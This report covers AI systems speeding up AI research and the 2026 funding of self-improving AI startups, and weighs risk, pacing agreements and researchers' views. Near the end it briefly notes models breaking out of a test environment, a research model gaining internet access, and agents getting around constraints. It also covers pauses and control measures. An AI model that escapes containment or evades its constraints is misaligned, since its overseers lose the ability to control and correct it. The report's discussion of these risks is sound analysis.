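The survey's figure was 9 percent per point, below the threshold of 15 percent for self-sustaining acceleration. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the pace. Its last column assumes that all of AI's help came with the latest nine points.

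| New pace, compared with the old | AI's effect on algorithmic progress | Gain per point, over 16 points | Gain per point, over 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 1.9 times | 2.1 times | 5 percent | 8 percent |
| 2.8 times | 2.7 times | 6 percent | 11 percent |

All of these are below the 15 percent threshold, but they probably understate AI's contribution to research effort. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling the pace takes more than twice the effort. If the exponent λ for duplicated work is 0.6, every percentage in the table rises by two thirds, and the highest reaches 18 percent. The threshold falls to 7 percent if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch estimates.

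The November data are therefore compatible with the September conclusion that the feedback is real but probably too weak to sustain itself, though they make it more likely that the feedback is getting stronger. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude is counted as leading a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

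Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the evidence similarly but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation assumes that the next doubling will come sooner than the last. One doubling can't show that, and testing it would take at least another year of measurements, with figures for staff and compute.

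### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, since anyone doing the same research could use a description of what speeds it up. The redactions cover bottlenecks, forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress. The calibration's threshold depends heavily on those estimates, so the people best placed to judge whether acceleration is sustaining itself can't publish their figures.

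In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version that METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using one of the private indicators, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

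METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* does propose that developers report their compute allocation, along with AI's share of research and how well people oversee AI agents. It gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, which outsiders have to take on trust until independent evaluators can check them. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations.

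Developers have begun to share pretraining loss, a measure that is harder to present misleadingly. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, responded on December 4 with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their skill at science and coding. The fall in loss over time also reflects both larger training runs and better methods. If the companies also published the compute behind each point, outsiders could separate the two effects and calculate how fast pretraining methods are improving.

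## 2026: who now funds self-improving AI, and why some hold back

On May 13, 2026, the company Recursive Superintelligence announced that it had raised $650 million to build AI that improves itself. It had fewer than 30 employees and no product. Google reportedly paid close to the same amount for DeepMind in 2014.

### The rounds of 2026

Recursive's eight founders include Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, and Richard Socher, its chief executive. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round with the investment firm Greycroft. According to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, Recursive first wants to train a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs" and use it to do AI research. In July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would run this research on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, under a multi-year $410 million agreement.

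Mirendil raised $200 million in June, six months after its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) describes the founders' plan to sell other organizations the kind of automated AI researcher that the largest developers build for themselves. Those developers' terms of service forbid outsiders to use their models this way.

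Discovery Loop raised the largest round. Jeff Dean, formerly Google DeepMind's chief scientist, founded it in August with three other Google veterans. In December, Dean (2026) reported in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion from Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Alphabet and others. More than 200 individuals also invested, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, had raised $1.1 billion, partly from a British government fund.

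Chinese funding rounds were much smaller. Chaoyan raised nearly 400 million yuan (a little under $60 million) within about three months of its founding, according to Huxiu's *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. A state-backed Shanghai fund invested in Chaoyan and two similar companies. Founders in China tend to be young academics, whereas most American founders come from large AI laboratories.

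| Company | Raised | Reported valuation | What its AI is meant to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | About $10 billion, in August talks | Its own models and infrastructure, later other science |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | – | Its own skill, through trial and error |
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million | $4.65 billion | Its own code, tools and training |
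| Mirendil | $200 million | $1 billion | Customers' AI models |
| Chaoyan | Under $60 million | – | A base model designed for making discoveries |

*Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites press reports for Discovery Loop's valuation. The company has not disclosed one.

### Companies built on self-improvement and companies labelled with it

Huxiu counts more than $5 billion invested in self-improving AI since the start of 2026, a total that depends on a broad definition. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any help AI gives in improving a model, while others use it only for a process that runs without people. Nearly every AI developer meets the first definition.

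A stricter test is whether the company means to use each improved system to make the next improvement. Recursive passes, at least in intention. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) reports that the company's AI will run experiments on its own code, the programs around it and the infrastructure that trains it. Discovery Loop passes too, since its agents work on the models and infrastructure the company itself uses. Mirendil builds the tool needed for this, but its customers might use it to predict which molecules could become drugs. The tool will be a self-improving system only if Mirendil also uses it to develop better versions of it.

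Ineffable belongs in a different group, because Silver's approach follows AlphaZero, which never changed its own learning method. Ricursive Intelligence, which people often confuse with Recursive, uses AI to design chips for other companies. Better chips eventually help train better AI, but this loop takes years because the chips have to be manufactured first.

Investors put about $2 billion into Recursive, Discovery Loop and Mirendil, the companies that plainly intend to build AI that improves itself. That is less than half of Huxiu's $5 billion total. Established firms also use the term. In September Alibaba's chief executive called recursive self-improvement the route to superintelligence, and Xiaomi described a new set of models as a key step along that route, based on a large reinforcement learning experiment. Scaling up reinforcement learning improves a model, but that doesn't mean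 the model devised the improvement.

Sakana AI had already worked on self-improving AI for two years when it set up its lab, and had built systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It therefore has better grounds than most for using the term, though nobody outside the company knows how much money the lab has.

### What two billion dollars buys

Epoch AI's figure of almost $10 billion for Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $109 million a day. At that rate, Discovery Loop's round would last 11 days, and Recursive's cloud agreement would last less than four days. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers. If a third of it went to research, Discovery Loop's round would pay for the same amount of research computing for about a month.

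These companies can't afford to train a leading model. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, Recursive's $410 million buys about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three fifths of what was used to train Grok 4 in 2025, with nothing left for experiments. The same money would pay for more than 18,000 repeats of the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 run. So the new companies can search widely for better agents, tools and training code, but they can't test what they find on the largest models. That is a serious handicap if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most valuable inventions show their full benefit only at large scale.

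Dean writes that Discovery Loop already runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". That may be true of the number of experiments per person. The company has 43 employees and has raised about $28 million per employee.

### What changed for investors

In 2018 the investors who met in Prague wanted a profit within five to ten years and thought general AI was too far away. Today's investors give several reasons for thinking differently.

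One argument for funding self-improving AI is that enlarging models and their training text brings smaller gains than it used to, so the industry needs another way to grow. GV describes self-improvement as a complement to pretraining, which it says still brings large gains. The evidence for a slowdown is mixed. Scaling laws have always implied diminishing returns, but METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before. If the gains from pretraining are shrinking, other methods have so far more than made up for it.

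Socher's own reason is that "AI is code, and AI can code." AI's ability to code is a change since EURISKO, whose edits to its own control code always produced bugs. But code is only part of a modern system. Most of what a language model has learned is in its parameters, which no agent can usefully edit as it would edit a program. The agent has to train the model again, which is the expensive part of improving it.

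Other investors are buying early because they expect the price to rise. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described four stages of AI: step-by-step reasoning, general agents, continual learning, and models that develop their successors. According to Huxiu, investors believe the industry is between the second and third stages, and want to invest in the fourth while companies are still cheap. One investor told the site that research might no longer be a cost that comes before the product, because it "may be the product itself". The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) makes the same point about Recursive, which treats the self-improvement loop as its business, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell models.

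How much the company must be worth if it succeeds depends mostly on how long investors expect to wait. By the present-value formula given earlier, an investor who requires 15 percent a year and buys at a valuation of $4.65 billion needs the company's expected value to reach about $9.4 billion in five years. A 5 percent chance that it will be worth $190 billion is enough. If the wait is 20 years, there must be a 5 percent chance that it will be worth $1.5 trillion. Both figures ignore the shares that later investors will take. Investors can buy at this price without being confident that self-improvement will work, but they have to expect to find out soon.

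Investors may not need to know whether self-improvement works. By October, Mirendil was in talks at a valuation of $5 billion, five times its valuation in June, and anyone who could sell at that price would make a large profit without a working self-improvement loop. No company had yet shown such a loop when Baidu paid 1 billion yuan (roughly $140 million) in July for Rixingji, another Chinese company on Huxiu's list. Famous researchers are also valuable to buyers even if their first idea fails. The investors Gazdik compared to sheep had been waiting for somebody else to make the first big move. By 2026 somebody had, and their habit of following others was now bringing money into the field.

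### Sellers among the backers

Many of these investors profit from the work whether or not it succeeds. Nvidia and AMD, which backed Recursive, make the chips it needs, and Nvidia also backed Mirendil. Recursive's agreement with Amazon is worth 63 percent of everything Recursive had raised, so a large part of the investors' money will probably go to a supplier. In Amazon's announcement, the AWS executive Jason Bennett says that self-improving AI "creates a compounding demand for compute". Amazon sells computing, so it would benefit from the demand he forecasts even if each round of experiments found less than the one before.

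The companies' reports of their own progress need similar caution. Dean writes that Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and is at least ten times as productive per person as anything its staff have seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he doesn't name. The number of loops doesn't measure how much the system improved. Weco's 99 rewrites also showed that a system can accept several changes that do nothing, because scores vary by chance.

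Recursive announced records on three public benchmarks, including the NanoGPT speedrun. Yet Huxiu wrote in October that Recursive had produced no verifiable research results and that no company had closed the loop. The claim about Recursive's results seems too harsh, because outsiders can check a training record. The claim that no company had closed the loop is consistent with the records, which show that a system can speed up a small program but don't show that it has become better at finding such speedups. Srikanth and colleagues, who built one of the better-tested systems, wrote in September that it "remains unclear" how well existing loops can make frontier AI research more efficient.

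### Danger, and Clune's case for going ahead

Many people who believe self-improvement will work oppose building it for that reason. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the online magazine Foom that the research was "unconscionable" and that people in the field treated it like an obscure problem in mathematics. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that it was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Anthropic, which is doing some of this work, says full self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control of AI, because each system would shape the next and could pass on faults that its makers had missed.

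Clune shares the worry and says that it has cost him many nights' sleep. He nevertheless gives three reasons for working on self-improving AI:

- It could cure diseases, end shortages and provide almost free education, and these benefits probably outweigh the risks.
- Humanity is certain to build it, so people who care about safety should take part.
- Open-ended search can make AI safer. In a method called Rainbow Teaming, for example, one AI searches for many different prompts that make another misbehave, so that developers can correct the faults.

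Krueger could accept the first reason and still want to wait. If superintelligence can cure leukemia, it can do so after researchers have learned to control it, though people will suffer in the meantime. That suffering is great, but it has to be weighed against the additional risk of going fast, not against the risk of building the technology at all.

The second reason justifies one person's choice of job better than it justifies the whole field's direction. Recursive has seven other founders, and larger companies are working on the same thing, so Clune's resignation would change little. But if every researcher reasons this way, their combined work makes the technology inevitable. As a founder, Clune also has a financial interest in the conclusion, though he had argued for this research long before anyone offered $650 million to fund it.

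The third reason has the best evidence, since automated searches find faults that people overlook. However, finding some faults doesn't prove that none remain. Clune has also co-written papers warning that open-ended algorithms are hard to make safe because they are creative and surprise the people who run them.

### Search that surprises its makers

Sakana AI reports that its evolving systems have drifted away from the problems they were built for, and that its agents have found ways around constraints. An investor or manager could object to this on practical grounds, even without fearing superintelligence, because a company can't easily promise customers or regulators what an open-ended search will and won't produce. In response, Sakana treats these failures as the main engineering problem and publishes its work openly. This approach is sensible for small systems that developers can stop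 and inspect, but it gets harder as the search runs longer and the system changes more of itself.

Even well-behaved systems produce results that are hard to judge. Many of the researchers in the interviews described below thought that AI lacked creativity, but two thought that it would generate ideas easily and struggle to tell good ones from bad. Experts with decades of experience often can't tell either. This limits any loop that runs without people, because a system that can't recognize a good change will keep bad ones.

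In 2025 Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, proposed "co-improvement" as an alternative. Developers would train AI to do research with people, from choosing problems to running experiments, and measure success by how much the people and the AI improve together. People would learn more as the AI did, and still understand the results. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be safer than removing people, and also faster, because full self-improvement may take a long time.

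For now, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested support the claim about speed, because their weakness was choosing what to study, and an expert could help with that. But if people keep the work that takes up a tenth of research time today and do it no faster, research can never go more than ten times as fast. A company whose AI no longer needed help would have a strong reason to drop the people. One professor interviewed about automated research expected companies to remove people "by all means" once they became the bottleneck. Co-improvement is therefore a good way to work now, but it will last only if companies choose oversight over speed or someone requires them to.

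### Scarce chips and surer profits

Compute used for self-improvement can't serve customers at the same time. Eleven of the 25 researchers in the interviews named compute as a possible limit on automated AI research.

Sakana AI replies that self-improvement can work on a modest budget. Its program ShinkaEvolve solved a hard optimization problem after trying only 150 candidate solutions, and the company wants to build the most sample-efficient self-improving system instead of the biggest. Sakana has good reason to want this approach to work, since it is based in Japan and has far less compute than its American rivals. ShinkaEvolve shows that a clever search can need few trials, but not that those trials can be inexpensive when each one requires training a large model.

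Large developers have reasons both to use their chips for research and to use them to serve paying customers. One former laboratory researcher estimated that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Customers would hardly pay ten times what computing costs, so on that estimate the chips are worth more to the company when used for research. But saving on salaries doesn't bring in cash to pay suppliers. A startup founder in the same interviews pointed out that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue.

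Coding models have eased this conflict, because developers can sell the same model that speeds up their own research. But the conflict could return in a different form. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes a possible "incentive flip", after which a model is worth more to its developer as a private researcher than as a product. Developers would then stop selling their best systems, and outsiders would know less about them.

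### Rules, thresholds and pauses

In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools that would let the world slow automated AI research if it had to, but they did not ask for a pause. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, shows that 533 of the 1,134 signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google.

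The signers wanted outside help because no company can easily slow down alone. Suppose two companies compete, and speeding up earns a company 3 units of profit but exposes each of them to 2 units of risk. Each company gains 1 unit by speeding up, whatever the other does. But if both speed up, each gets 3 units of profit and 4 of risk, so both are worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual way out is an agreement that both sides can verify.

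On September 4, state legislators behind three AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a common framework for pacing AI development, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). A week later, Amodei published a plan for slowing down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes the hardest part of the plan, an international "speed limit" on AI that can develop improved versions of itself. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

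That is true only if rivals slow down too. If one country went at three times the normal pace and another at ten times, the faster one would be seven years of progress ahead after one year. President Trump objected to the slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists two further pressures against slowing down: competition from China and the roughly 40 percent of the US stock market tied to hopes for AI.

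Some companies have adopted rules of their own. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September that ranks human control above capability and autonomy, according to THE Journal. Under the draft, its models must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than get around a rule. A self-improving system that followed the code would have to abandon a useful change when told to. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train models, and the code governs how models behave, not how fast the company develops them.

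In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. It based this on the models and pace of progress it expects rather than on what it has observed in current models. Declaring it early is the cautious choice, because waiting to measure the acceleration might leave too little time to act. But outsiders can't check the declaration, because it rests on Anthropic's private forecasts.

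OpenAI is the only leading developer known to have stopped. It paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it resumed after the second pause with new controls, including a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. The pauses show that a leading company can survive a temporary stop. However, they were short and came in response to containment failures, so they don't show whether a company would stop because its research was going too well.

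OpenAI has also written that fast self-improvement is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue" and that any decision should depend on human control and democratic choice. In the same announcement, it reported that it had built an automated research intern and repeated its aim of building an automated researcher by March 2028. These positions are compatible if OpenAI means to build the ability and then decide how far to use it, but competition would make that decision much harder than deciding not to build it.

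### What AI researchers think

The most detailed study of researchers' opinions dates from just before most of this money arrived. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, most of them at leading companies or universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed doubt at some point in their interviews that the process would become explosive, usually for technical reasons.

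Of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear opinion on the path to automated AI research, 12 expected existing trends to be enough. Researchers at the leading companies mostly agreed, while academics more often thought a conceptual breakthrough was missing. Interviewees offered three explanations for this difference: believers tend to leave universities for the companies, people inside the companies have seen skeptical predictions fail, and companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate.

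The academics were cautious partly because they worried about their careers. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics avoided it for fear of losing funding. A similar stigma had kept academics away from Good's idea before 2010, and it evidently persisted in universities for years after the companies began discussing self-improvement openly.

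The sample can't show how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 157 who did not take part may well have been less interested in the subject than the 25 who did. The researchers found seven of the 25 by searching for papers about self-improvement or automated research. Krueger, one of the three authors, is a prominent opponent of such research, though the interviews include plenty of disagreement with him.

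Self-improving AI may since have become more respectable. In 2025 a Chinese professor told the interviewers that people in China thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that companies there just wanted to use AI to make money. A year later, Alibaba's chief executive was publicly endorsing self-improvement. The organizers of a workshop on the subject at ICLR in April 2026 expected more than 500 people to attend. When Foom asked why their proposal said so little about safety, one of them said the field was at an early stage but they would welcome safety research.

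### Do few still pursue it?

The claim that nobody funds self-improving AI is now false. Three companies raised about $2 billion in seven months specifically to build it, and the leading developers spend far more on automating their own research. The claim that few pursue it still has some truth in relative terms. Even Huxiu's generous figure of $5 billion is about 0.5% of the $1 trillion or more a year that JPMorgan's projection implies for new data centers, and Recursive and Discovery Loop together employ only about 70 people, according to their latest figures.

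Thousands of researchers now use AI to help build better AI, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that they have done so for years. Far fewer try to make a system that gets better at improving itself, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that few of those researchers properly test whether it has. Large-scale work on Clune's original program also remains rare. Recursive has the founders and some of the money for it, but has not disclosed which methods it will use.

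The number of organizations able to run the whole self-improvement loop on a leading model has hardly grown. Running it takes tens of billions of dollars a year and access to the model's parameters, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private. A university group can let an agent rewrite its own tools for about $22,000, but its members would have to work for the company that owns a leading model to retrain that model with what the agent discovers.
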